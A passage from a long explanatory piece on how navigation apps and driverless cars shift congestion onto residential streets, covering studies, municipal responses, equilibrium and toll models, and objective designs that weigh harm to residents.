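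The researchers then ran a road test with 15 drivers who had never driven in the area. Each drove three times, at rush hour, between two points about 3.5 km apart on a congested main road, with instructions to arrive as quickly as possible. They had one of three kinds of device:

| Device | Drivers out of five who left the main road on the first, second and third drives |
|---|---|
| Showed side streets and gave directions | 1, 3, 3 |
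| Showed side streets, gave no directions | 0, 1, 0 |
| Gave directions, didn't show side streets | 1, 1, 1 |

The directions seem to have followed the main road at first, so the drivers who left it chose to. A device that shows side streets and recalculates after every wrong turn makes leaving the main road less risky. The one driver who left it without directions got lost and arrived later than the others. But each group had five drivers, so a couple of adventurous people could explain the whole difference, and one person made all three detours in the last group.

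Kubota and colleagues also compared nine regions of Japan and found somewhat more crashes on narrow roads in regions where more drivers looked for shortcuts on a screen. Nine regions is a very small sample, and the regions differ in many other ways, such as how congested their main roads are.

Routing apps recommend shortcuts even to drivers who weren't looking for one, and they recommend the same shortcut to many of them. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in three Italian cities and found that it converged on fewer roads as more drivers used the apps.

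### Ninety news stories

The companies that run the apps have released little of their data, so Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, turned to newspapers. They screened 3,052 articles published between 2010 and 2023 and kept 90, each about a separate case in which navigation technology had caused trouble for a community. Then they sorted the complaints into eight kinds:

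| Harm | Articles |
|---|---|
| Congestion | 34 |
| Heavy trucks on unsuitable roads | 21 |
| Drivers breaking traffic laws | 16 |
| Fears about safety | 14 |
| Daily inconvenience for residents | 13 |
| Damage to roads, vehicles and property | 11 |
| Accidents | 9 |
| Noise and air pollution | 8 |

Some articles are counted more than once. In one case of inconvenience, a New Jersey student was late for class because traffic had blocked in a car parked outside the house. In 2022, a truck guided by its navigation system got stuck on a railroad crossing in a village in Kent.

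Kubota and colleagues summarize an earlier German survey. In 2008 the automobile club ADAC wrote to 1,630 municipalities, and 61 percent of those that replied reported problems due to navigation devices. Nearly all the problems again involved heavy trucks. Many of these cases occur because the device lacks information rather than because its objective ignores residents. For example, a device that has no record of a bridge's height will send a truck under it even though the driver would gladly go another way.

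Newspaper articles are a reasonable source for identifying the kinds of harm that occur, but they don't reliably show how often each kind happens. Schade and colleagues searched only in English, and 79 of the 90 articles came from Britain and the United States. Newspapers are more likely to report a line of cars outside a school than a slight rise in noise, so pollution may be more common than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. The researchers also warn that heavy coverage of one town, Leonia in New Jersey, may have skewed the collection.

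The study also can't show how much of the traffic the apps caused. It excluded articles about cut-through traffic that didn't mention navigation, so all the remaining articles attribute the traffic to navigation.

### Leonia and Miguel Street

Leonia is about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, which leads to Manhattan. Its mayor, Judah Zeigler, said that 4,000 vehicles used Fort Lee Road to reach the bridge on a normal day and 12,000 when there was a problem on the highways or the bridge, according to CBS New York's *Out-Of-Town Drivers Banned From Using Leonia As Shortcut To George Washington Bridge*. In January 2018 the town closed about 60 side streets to outsiders during the morning and evening rush. Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail.

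The police chief, Thomas Rowe, persuaded the navigation companies to program the closures into their apps, and Daily Voice reported that this worked. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018), the mayor also described far fewer cars, though local businesses complained that they were losing customers. The town's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If so, the drop in traffic came entirely from the signs and the apps. A closure on the map is a hard constraint because it removes the road from the app's route search.

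Jacqueline Rosa, a driver from nearby Edgewater, sued Leonia over the closures, and the state's Department of Transportation joined the case. On August 30, 2018, a judge voided the ordinances because they affected a state road and the department hadn't approved them (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). He also told Leonia to inform the app companies that the streets were open again.

Leonia passed new ordinances, which the state also rejected. An appeals court upheld that rejection in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The state's traffic counts had shown that Leonia's rush-hour patterns were "not attributable to cut-through traffic exiting the highways" to reach the bridge on local streets. Leonia had relied on a 1998 traffic study, which predates routing apps.

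This casts some doubt on the best-known example of the problem. The state was the town's opponent in court, but it had traffic counts, while the town had an old study. The mayor's figures don't settle the matter, because they cover one road and don't show how many drivers turned onto the side streets. The state's finding doesn't rule out every kind of shortcut either. Rosa drove through Leonia every day on the way home, which is cut-through traffic even though the trip didn't end at the bridge.

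In San Francisco, residents complained about routing apps after the city spent 16 months and $3.1 million rebuilding the intersection of Bosworth and Diamond streets in the Glen Park neighborhood. Mobility Lab suggests that the plan may have backfired and describes residents as being in a standoff with the apps. In May 2018, *Glen Park in the News* (World, 2018) drew neighbors' attention to a San Francisco Chronicle story about increased traffic on Miguel Street, a narrow street in the neighborhood. Separating the effect of the new intersection from that of the apps would require traffic counts from before and after the rebuilding.

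### How much of the traffic is due to the apps

One defense of the apps is that the streets are public. New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, cited guidance from 1955 that towns can't close their streets to outsiders, according to CBS New York's *N.J. Towns Ordered To End Ban On Out-Of-Town Drivers*. The sociologist Antoine Courmont, who studies the apps in France, told AlgorithmWatch that they do "nothing illegal" and only extend the old practice of taking shortcuts. This is a sound reply to anyone who wants to punish the drivers, but it doesn't show that the traffic is harmless, because a negative side effect can be legal.

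The apps also have benefits. Kubota and colleagues cite Dutch research in which navigation devices shortened drives in unfamiliar places by 16 percent, which leaves less time for a crash.

Another defense is that congestion pushes drivers off main roads with or without an app. Drivers used Leonia as a shortcut for decades before smartphones. *Traffic Environment Evaluation of "Loopholes" Using ETC2.0 Data and GIS Information* (Sekine, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern among Japanese commuters, with jams on main roads sending some vehicles into nearby residential areas. But an app can make a shortcut much busier, because drivers no longer need local knowledge to find it.

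It is difficult to measure how much traffic routing apps add to residential streets. City Monitor reports that traffic on London's minor roads rose from 6.6 billion vehicle miles in 2009 to 10.4 billion in 2019, an increase of 58 percent, while traffic on its main roads barely changed. Apps sending cars onto side streets could have caused this, but so could main roads that were already full, or more taxis and delivery vans visiting people's homes. A resident quoted in the same article guessed that a quarter of the cars on her street were cabs.

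City Monitor cites a UC Berkeley finding that about 75 percent of app users in Los Angeles spent more than four minutes of each hour on local roads, while over 70 percent of other drivers spent less. The article presents this as proof that apps are the root cause of traffic on residential streets. However, people are more likely to open an app when they expect a jam or don't know the way, and such drivers might use more local roads anyway. A better test would compare traffic on the same street with and without the app's recommendation, but only the app companies could run it.

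Residents can also misjudge the cause of congestion. StreetLight Data found that local trips and inbound commuters contributed a good deal to traffic jams that people in California's Napa Valley blamed on tourists and cut-through commuters. The company sells traffic measurements, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

Sometimes the shortcut doesn't even help the driver. *Analysis of driving characteristics and effectiveness in travel time savings by rat-runners*, a study in Matsuyama, Japan, found that signal timing and waiting to rejoin the main road reduced the time saved. In *No thoroughfare street in Studio City, CA*, a post on Waze's forum, a resident complained that the app's shortcut was slower than the main road and that getting out of the street took over 10 minutes. If that is right, the app's travel times were wrong, and correcting them would help both drivers and residents.

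### What the companies do about complaints

Waze has kept streets on its map as long as people can legally drive on them. Los Altos Hills, California, asked the company to remove three roads but was unsuccessful because Waze doesn't consider such requests, according to *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic* (Brasuell, 2017). Leonia was more successful because it had passed an ordinance. Rowe called the company "extremely helpful and extremely cooperative", the Butler Eagle reported.

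Waze's policy of not removing streets on request is easy to defend, because otherwise every neighborhood would have a reason to ask, and those with the most persistent residents would shift their traffic onto the others. But the policy leaves the whole burden on the town, which has to change the law or the road before the app will change the route.

Waze also exchanges data with local governments through a program called Waze for Cities. In October 2014, it began receiving notice of planned closures from Los Angeles County and supplying the county with reports of crashes and hazards. In Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people near Paris, the mayor and a volunteer map editor found that some streets were misclassified and that the map had not been updated to account for a new road bypassing the town. Six months after the two began working together, a councilor told AlgorithmWatch that some residents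 saw an improvement and others saw none.

Better information could at least partly solve Rungis's problem, but a correct map doesn't keep drivers off a street that really is two minutes faster. The councilor also thought the program must work better for bigger cities, because a small town rarely has an employee to spare for it.

Google, Apple and Waze gave AlgorithmWatch no comment on its findings, and City Monitor got no substantive answer from Google or Waze.

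### Slowing or closing the street

Towns can make a shortcut slower with speed humps, narrower lanes and one-way streets. Routing apps record the lower speeds and eventually stop recommending the shortcut. According to Mobility Lab, Seattle has rebuilt residential junctions as roundabouts and allowed parking on both sides of some streets, which cut their drivable width from 36 feet to 12.

Lowering the speed limit may not add enough time to cancel a shortcut's advantage. French towns often reduce the limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens the drive from 72 to 120 seconds per kilometer. At 48 extra seconds per kilometer, a shortcut that saves two minutes would need 2.5 km of slower street to lose its advantage. The lower limit also works only if drivers obey it, because Waze uses measured speeds, not the legal limit, according to the editor who spoke to AlgorithmWatch. If people ignore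 the signs on an empty street, the app will record a fast road and recommend it to more drivers. Speed humps are more reliable because they slow everyone down, including residents.

Schade and colleagues reviewed newspaper coverage of measures to keep app-routed traffic off residential streets. Street closures appeared in 10 articles, signs in nine, lower speed limits in seven and turn bans in six. The articles described 19 of the 26 measures that governments tried as successful, but only one of the six that residents tried on their own. The residents' methods included homemade signs and false accident reports meant to make the app send drivers elsewhere.

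In *Effectiveness of Awareness Campaign on Rat-runners*, Kojima and Kubota (2008) tested a campaign by neighbors on a dangerous street in a Japanese city, and traffic fell by about 10 percent.

In these articles, "successful" usually means that the cars left the street in question. In SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, Savino says the cars may simply reappear in the next neighborhood. In the invented network, closing the residential street during the jam puts the driver back on the main road only because there is no third route. If there were a second side street that took 10 minutes, the app would recommend it instead.

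Britain's low-traffic neighborhoods address part of this problem by blocking through routes across a whole area while keeping access for residents, deliveries and emergency services. City Monitor reports that they greatly reduce cut-through traffic. The cars may still crowd the roads around the edge of the area.

Closing a road doesn't always have that effect. SFCTA's *Inner Sunset Transportation Study* notes that after San Francisco closed roads in Golden Gate Park to cars, traffic on major streets nearby fell between 2019 and 2021. The pandemic kept many commuters at home in those years, so the drop may be due more to the pandemic than to the closures. On March 14, 2025, the city closed the Upper Great Highway, a road along the ocean. The map company HERE Technologies, in *What happens to traffic when you turn a historic highway* (2025), describes commuters frustrated by delays and nearby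 residents enjoying the quiet.

Signs, campaigns and fines depend on a driver who can choose to ignore the app. A robotaxi has no driver, and the sign a neighbor put up on the Atlanta cul-de-sac only left eight Waymos stuck.

### The French decree

France has tried to give towns a way to influence the apps without rebuilding or closing roads. A decree of August 2022 aims to "avoid encouraging massive use of secondary roads for through traffic". According to AlgorithmWatch, the authorities responsible for a road can mark sections that drivers shouldn't use as relief routes when a main road is jammed. They enter these sections in BD Topo, a national map database that the state's geographic institute runs with the transport ministry. App companies can then find the marked sections for the whole country in one place, and mayors no longer have to contact each company separately.

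The database lets towns give the apps information they lacked. A town can report that a road runs past a school or that its surface is too weak for trucks, which travel times don't show. The mark changes a route only if the app's developers use it in the search, either to penalize the road or to exclude it from through routes.

In 2023, a year after the decree, its effect on routes was still unclear. Matthieu Le Masson, the project's manager at the geographic institute, spoke to AlgorithmWatch mostly about what the database would do. In Tremuson, a Breton town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway, mayor Yves Orgebin said that apps still sent cars and heavy trucks through the center as soon as delays appeared, and sometimes when the expressway was hardly congested. An earlier mayor had tried road repairs and traffic calming, and the town hall's attempts to reach the app companies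 had failed.

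## What happens when most drivers follow a routing app

A shortcut can save a lot of time for the first driver who takes it, but none for anyone once it becomes popular. Routing apps don't account for the delay that each driver causes others. This hardly matters while few people use the apps, but it can shape traffic across a whole area when most people do.

### A thousand cars and two roads

Suppose 1,000 cars make the same trip every morning. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A residential street takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 100 cars on it, so with x cars it takes 10 + x/100 minutes.

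If everyone starts on the main road, the first driver to try the street saves 10 minutes. When 500 cars use the street, it takes 15 minutes and is still faster, so the apps keep recommending it. The shift ends when the street also takes 20 minutes, which happens when all 1,000 cars are there. This is an equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver can save time by being the only one to change route. Every trip now takes 20 minutes, as it would if the street didn't exist.

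According to *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), the economist Frank Knight described the idea in 1924 in a reply to Pigou, and John Wardrop applied it to road networks in 1952.

To find a better split, add up the time that all the drivers spend:

T(x) = x(10 + x/100) + 20(1,000 − x) = 20,000 − 10x + x²/100.

This total is lowest at x = 500, where its slope, −10 + x/50, equals zero. Half the drivers then take 15 minutes and half take 20, for an average of 17.5. This is the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total burden on everyone counted, which so far means only drivers. Compared with the equilibrium, 500 drivers arrive five minutes sooner and nobody has a longer trip.

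The optimum doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the main road can save almost five minutes by switching to the street. A driver who joins x cars on the street delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or x/100 minutes in total. When 500 cars are already there, the newcomer saves five minutes and delays the others by a total of five minutes. Every driver who switches after that delays the others by more than the switch saves. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) uses such externalities to explain why an equilibrium does not minimize congestion.

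The total can also include the harm to people who live on the street. If the noise, danger and blocked driveways from each passing car are together equivalent to four minutes, the total becomes 20,000 − 6x + x²/100, which is lowest at x = 300. The street then takes 13 minutes and the drivers' average rises to 17.9, so sparing the residents 200 cars adds 24 seconds to the average driver's trip.

### The toll that produces each result

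A toll can hold any of these splits in place by making the two routes equally costly to a driver. Measured in minutes, it has to equal the time that the street saves:

toll = 20 − (10 + x/100) = 10 − x/100.

For 500 cars, the toll is worth five minutes, which is the delay one more car causes other drivers. For 300 cars, it is worth seven minutes, made up of three minutes of delay to other drivers and four minutes of harm to residents. If drivers value their time at $18 an hour, the tolls are $1.50 and $2.10.

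| Cars on the street | Toll, in minutes | Average drive, in minutes | Drivers' time plus harm to residents, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20.0 | 24,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 17.5 | 19,500 |
| 300 | 7 | 17.9 | 19,100 |
| 0 | 10 | 20.0 | 20,000 |

Closing the street (the last row) achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement, and the town doesn't need to estimate anything. But this is only true at rush hour. If just 300 cars made the trip, they would all get through the street in 13 minutes, and sending them to the main road would delay each driver by seven minutes to save the residents four. Leonia avoided this mistake by closing its side streets only during the morning and evening rush.

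The toll alone leaves drivers no better off than before. A driver who makes the 15-minute trip pays a toll worth five minutes of their time, and so does no better than one who spends 20 minutes on the main road. The city collects the value of all 2,500 minutes saved as revenue, five minutes' worth from each of 500 cars. Drivers gain only if the city spends that money on something they want, which may be why it is hard to win support for tolls.

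Speed humps are worse for drivers. Humps that add five minutes to the street also leave 500 cars on it, but every trip takes 20 minutes and the humps raise no revenue. Residents benefit, but the time drivers could have saved is lost. Cabannes finds a similar loss in a simplified model of Fremont, California, where the city's best countermeasure raises the freeway's share of commuters from 80 to 85 percent but makes the commute about 4 percent longer.

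### Braess's paradox

The street in the two-road example does drivers no harm, but in 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that an extra road can slow everyone down. Suppose 1,000 cars can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute per 100 cars, and a wide stretch, which always takes 12 minutes. The first route starts with its narrow stretch, and the second ends with its narrow stretch. The cars split evenly, and every trip takes 5 + 12 = 17 minutes. Now suppose a one-minute back street connects the end of the first route's narrow stretch to the start of the second's. The first driver to use it needs only about 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 minutes, so others follow until all 1,000 cars use both narrow stretches and every trip takes 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 minutes. No driver goes back to a wide stretch, because that trip would take 10 + 12 = 22 minutes.

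Routing apps can cause Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes trips longer, without anyone building a road, because they show drivers back streets they didn't know. Cabannes works through one example network in which every trip gets longer as more people use apps, and another in which every trip gets shorter, so the paradox doesn't always occur. Lorente Martínez treats it as common, arguing that apps cause it by taking drivers off a jammed highway and back on again, and cites the Cheonggyecheon project in Seoul, where the city removed a highway to uncover a stream. Better traffic after a highway is removed is weak evidence for the paradox, though, because some people may have stopped driving there.

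### More traffic on small roads in Los Angeles

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) models traffic on a map of Los Angeles where only some drivers use a routing app. App users take the fastest route. The other drivers know little about small roads or current delays, and favor big roads because these seem safe and quick. The paper's conclusions also apply to driverless cars that follow a shortest-path program.

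The researchers varied the share of drivers with apps and computed the equilibrium for each share. Slides by Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, show the method on three roads. The program first puts all the traffic on the quickest road. It then repeatedly recalculates the travel times and moves some cars to whichever road is now quickest, until the times settle.

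Routing apps made the road system as a whole more efficient and reduced total driving. But they also added up to 340,000 vehicle miles an hour on low-capacity roads, according to a passage in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). The researchers describe this as a threefold increase, compared with a drop of only 10 percent on high-capacity roads. As more drivers used apps, the share of all drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on small roads rose sharply.

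The two percentages differ so much because the big roads had far more traffic to begin with. If traffic on small roads tripled by gaining 340,000 miles, it started at about 170,000. For total driving to fall, the big roads must have lost more than 340,000 miles. That was 10 percent of their traffic, so they started with more than 3.4 million miles, at least 20 times as much as the small roads. A diversion that freeway drivers would barely notice can therefore overwhelm a residential street.

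The direction of this result follows almost directly from the assumption that drivers without apps avoid small roads, since giving them apps must then put more cars there. The size of the increase is more informative, and it depends on how strongly real drivers avoid those roads.

Cabannes found some support in traffic measurements nearby. Rush-hour flow on one I-210 freeway exit ramp in Arcadia roughly tripled between 2014 and 2017. Travel times on alternative routes through local streets rose by about 20 percent from 2014 to 2015, while travel times on the freeway hardly changed. At busy times, the freeway and some of the local routes took about equally long, as expected at equilibrium. The traffic counters recorded cars leaving the freeway but not where they went next or whether the driver had an app, so Cabannes calls the apps a likely cause and says that nobody can measure the overall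 effect without data on whole trips.

Cabannes also shows that, in a model of Los Angeles, one side road was faster than the freeway only until about 35 percent of drivers had routing apps. Beyond that, drivers on other trips had congested it.

### Fewer roads in Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia and colleagues used recommendations from real apps and reached what looks like the opposite result. From GPS records of private cars, they estimated how many people drive between each pair of neighborhoods in the three cities during the busiest hour of the morning. They then requested routes for these trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and simulated the traffic with SUMO. They raised the share of drivers who followed an app from zero to 100 percent in steps of 10, and repeated each step ten times with different drivers following the app.

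They measured route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car used. It rose very slightly at first, by about 1 percent at most, until somewhere between a quarter and half of the drivers followed an app. Then it fell. The table shows the position when everyone followed one, with the range across the different services:

| City | Fall in road segments used | Share of CO₂ on the largest roads, without apps | Share with everyone on an app |
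|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

The largest roads make up only about 6 percent of each network. In one case in Milan, cars used 51,967 road segments without TomTom's fastest routes and 49,848 with them, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*).

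The apps often reduced emissions. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent when every driver used them. In Rome, Google Maps helped most when 40 percent of drivers used it, and at higher rates the benefit shrank and then reversed. Emissions with Bing Maps ended up as much as 9 percent higher than with no app. TomTom's fuel-saving routes showed much the same pattern, since a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when thousands take it.

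To find the cause, the researchers simulated a grid of identical streets. When all the cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed the fastest route, even though they used fewer streets. When a second stream of cars crossed the first in the middle of the grid, the benefit leveled off, as it had in the real cities. This seems to happen more because many drivers' best routes meet at the same junctions than because the drivers use few roads.

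### How both results can hold

Traffic can grow on small roads even as cars use fewer roads in total. In a hypothetical town with a main road and ten side streets, 900 drivers take the main road without apps and 10 take each side street. With apps, 700 take the main road and 300 take the fastest side street. Traffic on side streets has tripled, as in Los Angeles, and the number of roads in use has dropped from 11 to two, as in Italy. Route diversity counts a street the same whether one car uses it or a thousand, so it doesn't measure the effect on the people on that one street.

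In simulations, routing apps drew cars away from big roads in Los Angeles and toward them in Italy. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers modeled driving without an app. In the Los Angeles model, drivers without an app stick to the big roads, so an app can only move them onto smaller ones. In the Italian model, Cornacchia and colleagues have these drivers take the route they believe is fastest, and simulate their errors by multiplying the travel time of each road segment by a random number between one and five. Errors that large send drivers down many small streets, and an app brings them back to the main roads. The results were similar when the upper limit was three or seven.

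Real drivers probably fall somewhere between hardly knowing the small roads and choosing routes at random. In the 2009 survey of Japanese drivers, most cut through residential streets with or without a navigation device, which suggests they know at least some of the small roads. But commuters who know a few good shortcuts aren't choosing at random.

The two studies also model the apps differently. In Thai and colleagues' Los Angeles model, routes adjust until no app user can find a faster one. The Italian simulations used routes based on typical traffic for the hour, to exclude accidents and roadworks, so cars didn't leave the main road when a jam formed. Residents' complaints are mostly about such jams. In October 2024, according to the earlier version of the Italian study, drivers who followed Google Maps around highway queues got stuck in mountain villages. The Italian study is the better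 guide to an ordinary morning because it uses routes that real apps recommend, while the Los Angeles model is better suited to a town beside a jammed freeway.

### Cars that learn by trial and error

Both studies assume that the app has a roughly correct travel time for each route. A driverless car could instead learn which routes to take from experience, earning a higher reward for a shorter trip. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when several cars learn this way at once.

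In one simulation, 22 drivers make the same short trip every day and choose between two routes. Cars on the shorter route have to give way to cars on the longer one. If everybody takes the shorter route, nobody has to give way and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everybody takes the longer route, the average trip takes 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switches to the shorter route alone has to wait for all the others. Both patterns are equilibria, so drivers can get stuck in the slower one.

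Starting from the good pattern, a single learning car that replaced one driver quickly found the right route. Ten learning cars then replaced ten drivers and had 8,000 simulated days, about 22 years, to learn. With five of the seven learning methods, the cars never settled and kept choosing almost at random. Average trips took 67.0 to 71.8 seconds, at least a quarter longer than before, and the human drivers lost about as much time as the learning cars. With the other two methods, the cars did settle, but only after far more days than real commuters would tolerate. For some methods, problems began with only three to five learning cars.

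Each car's best choice depends on the other cars, which are all still experimenting. A car that learns on Monday that the short route is quick may find it slow on Tuesday because four others have switched to it. When the human drivers could also change routes in response, the two successful methods still settled, but trips averaged 70.1 and 72.3 seconds, longer than in the bad pattern.

The five unsettled methods did not always harm human drivers. When everyone started on the slower route, human drivers were about five seconds faster, while the learning cars lost more than 10 seconds each.

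This is good evidence that some standard learning methods perform badly on a shared road, even a very simple one. It is weak evidence about today's apps, which calculate routes from measured speeds and don't experiment in this way. A company could also train its cars in a simulator and put them on the street only once their route choices had stabilized. Psarou and colleagues reply that existing simulators are too crude, particularly in how they model people's route choices, and that some of the learning would have to happen in real traffic. They also argue that central control may speed up the learning but would require travelers to disclose their destinations.

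### Individual, collective and hybrid search

Better learning would not remove the conflict between the individual's fastest route and everyone else's interests. Lorente Martínez argues that this conflict comes from how designers define the problem. A route search is individual if it looks for the best trip for one driver and treats the rest of the traffic as part of the surroundings, like a closed bridge. It is collective if it plans for all the cars together, even though some will have slower trips. Either kind must also exclude illegal or useless solutions, such as minimizing congestion by having no cars.

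Lorente Martínez believes that collective search will suit driverless cars, which can coordinate, but that people driving today won't accept it. Until cars are driverless, apps should use a hybrid search, which still looks for a good route for each driver but rates routes by a combined measure of the driver's cost and the effect on overall traffic.

One way to write this down is to score a route as the driver's own time plus a weight, k, times the delay caused to others. In the two-road example, the street then scores 10 + x/100 + k × x/100, and it matches the main road's 20 when

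x = 1,000 / (1 + k).

A weight of zero gives the equilibrium, with 1,000 cars on the street, and a weight of one gives the system optimum, with 500. A weight of one half puts about 667 cars there. The average trip then takes 17.8 minutes, which is almost 90 percent of the possible saving, and drivers on the main road take 3.3 minutes longer than those on the street, compared with five minutes longer at the system optimum.

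Hybrid search may still send drivers through residential streets to bypass a jam if its measure covers only traffic, although Lorente Martínez expects it to rule this out. Thai and colleagues found that apps reduced total driving while filling small roads, and even the system optimum in the example leaves half the cars on the street. To protect the residents, the measure has to include the harm to them separately.

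### Paying for shortcuts with tokens

To put hybrid search into practice, Lorente Martínez suggests using an artificial currency for roads, which Mauro Salazar and colleagues proposed in 2020. Every driver starts with the same number of tokens. Drivers use up tokens when they take a route that burdens others and earn them when they take a considerate one. They can't buy or trade tokens, so they have to take the slower road on some days to be able to take a shortcut on others.

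Suppose a city wants 300 of the 1,000 cars to take the street. It could charge drivers seven tokens to take the street and give them three for taking the main road, so that the 2,100 tokens spent each day equal the 2,100 earned. Each driver can then afford the street on three days out of ten and will save it for the days when being late matters most. Over time, everyone's trip averages 17.9 minutes, and nobody pays money. Under a toll, the same well-paid drivers might take the street every day.

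Salazar and colleagues simulated such a scheme on two roads. According to Lorente Martínez, it reached the system optimum and caused drivers substantially less discomfort than a central planner who assigned the best routes without knowing who was in a hurry. The result is encouraging for commuters who make the same trip every day. It is less clear how the scheme would handle visitors who have no tokens or drivers who decline to join. Somebody would also have to record which road each participant takes.

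### Would drivers leave a considerate app?

Lorente Martínez calls an unfixed side effect a design choice because, in his view, developers are accepting it for the sake of a good product, much as they stop improving a program when further improvement isn't worth the effort. He thinks developers should have to remove antisocial behavior once somebody detects it. He also fears that people who get used to small harms from apps will object less to serious ones from later systems.

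One objection to considerate routing is that an app that sends people on slower routes will lose users to apps that don't. If so, no company can realistically adopt it alone. Lorente Martínez raises this objection and concedes that considerate routing would bring its full benefits only if all the apps adopted it.

In the two-road example, suppose two competing apps have 500 users each. One always recommends the fastest route, so its users take the street and arrive in 15 minutes. The other is designed to keep the street to 500 cars, so it sends its users down the main road, which takes 20 minutes. This minimizes total travel time, but only because all of the second app's users take the slower road. As they switch to the first app, the street fills up again until everyone's trip takes 20 minutes, so switching saves them no time.

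A dominant app is in a stronger position. With 800 of the 1,000 drivers, it could send 300 down the street and 500 along the main road, and rotate drivers between the two routes. Its users would average 18.1 minutes, compared with 20 if everyone used the fastest-route app. But any one of them could still cut the trip to 15 minutes by switching to the smaller rival.

How quickly drivers would leave an app that gives them slower routes depends on whether they notice. A driver can't easily tell how long the other road would have taken, and the differences may be small. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which routes close to the system optimum cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 percent and shortened individual trips by one to three minutes. Google has tested a mild version in ten American cities. For six months, it alternated from day to day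 between its normal routes and routes that avoided certain congested stretches when an alternative took about as long. Speeds on those stretches rose by about 2 percent. An app can therefore spread traffic out a little, but the test doesn't show that users would accept losing five minutes, because the alternatives were about equally fast.

Companies already depart from the fastest route in some ways. TomTom describes its fastest option as the shortest travel time "while keeping the routes sensible", and both TomTom and Google offer routes that save fuel. Saving fuel benefits the driver, but avoiding a residential street mostly benefits other people. Cornacchia and colleagues also point out that an app can't make drivers follow its advice or reliably predict who will.

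The objection is therefore strongest against asking one company to make a large sacrifice. It doesn't excuse a company that refuses a small change, such as dropping a shortcut that saves 20 seconds. In that case, Lorente Martínez's charge that this is a design choice seems fair. The objection also has little force against a toll or a rule that covers every app, because users would then have no better app to switch to.

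Robotaxis change the competition in one respect, since the passenger doesn't pick the route. If one company owned all 1,000 cars, it would have its own reason to put only 500 on the street, because its cars would delay each other. It would have no such reason to go down to 300, because the people living on the street aren't its passengers.

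## Ways to make the objective count the harm

Designers who adjust an objective's weights by hand can only correct for harms they have already noticed. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several more general methods, but have tested them mostly in gridworlds, simulated worlds of at most a few hundred squares. The hydrant and residential street cases are therefore harder than the published tests.

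### Ranked objectives with slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, rank two objectives instead of adding them together. The system first finds the best possible result for its task. It then looks at every option that falls short of the best by no more than a permitted loss, called the slack, and picks the one that does the least harm. If V is an option's value for the task and δ is the slack, an option qualifies when

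V(best) − V(option) ≤ δ.

On the invented block with three stopping places, the task is to serve the passenger, so V depends only on closeness and free curb space. The hydrant scores 0.70, the bike lane 0.65 and the loading zone 0.22.

| Slack | Places that qualify | Where the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Hydrant | Hydrant |
| 0.05 to just under 0.48 | Hydrant and bike lane | Whichever the designer rates as less harmful |
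| 0.48 or more | All three | Loading zone |

With this method, the designer only has to rate the harms against each other and decide how much service to give up, not how many meters of walking equal one blocked hydrant. But reaching the loading zone requires a slack of more than two-thirds of the best service score, which a company might not accept.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a procedure for finding the smallest slack that avoids all harm. The procedure solves the task once with every action allowed and again with the harmful actions removed, and the slack is the difference between the two results. On the invented block, that is 0.70 − 0.22 = 0.48. If a van occupied the loading zone, no harmless place would be left, so the procedure would return infinity and a person would have to choose the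 slack.

They tested the method on a simulated car crossing a 15-by-15 grid with puddles. Each move added one unit to the trip's total at high speed and two at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle brought a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. The car could always avoid splashing by slowing down, and the slack it needed was typically within 15 percent of the trip's total. This was an easy case, since a slack of 15 percent on the invented block would be about 0.1, enough for the bike lane but far too little for the loading zone.

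A trip also involves many decisions, so small losses can add up. To keep the total within δ, the method permits a loss of only (1 − γ)δ at each step, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, as in the puddle test, the car can lose at most one-twentieth of δ at each step. For it to give up all 0.48 in a single step, δ would have to be at least 9.6. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work claiming that programs can ignore this limit and still be useful in practice, though they lose the guarantee that the total loss stays within δ.

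Slack in a routing app is easy to explain to drivers. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone willing to arrive at most 20 percent later than by the fastest route. In the invented network with a jam, the residential street takes nine minutes and the main road takes 11. A 20 percent slack allows 10.8 minutes, so the app would still recommend the residential street, whereas a slack of two minutes would keep the driver on the main road. If a worse jam made the main road take 13 minutes, the app would need a slack of four minutes to recommend it.

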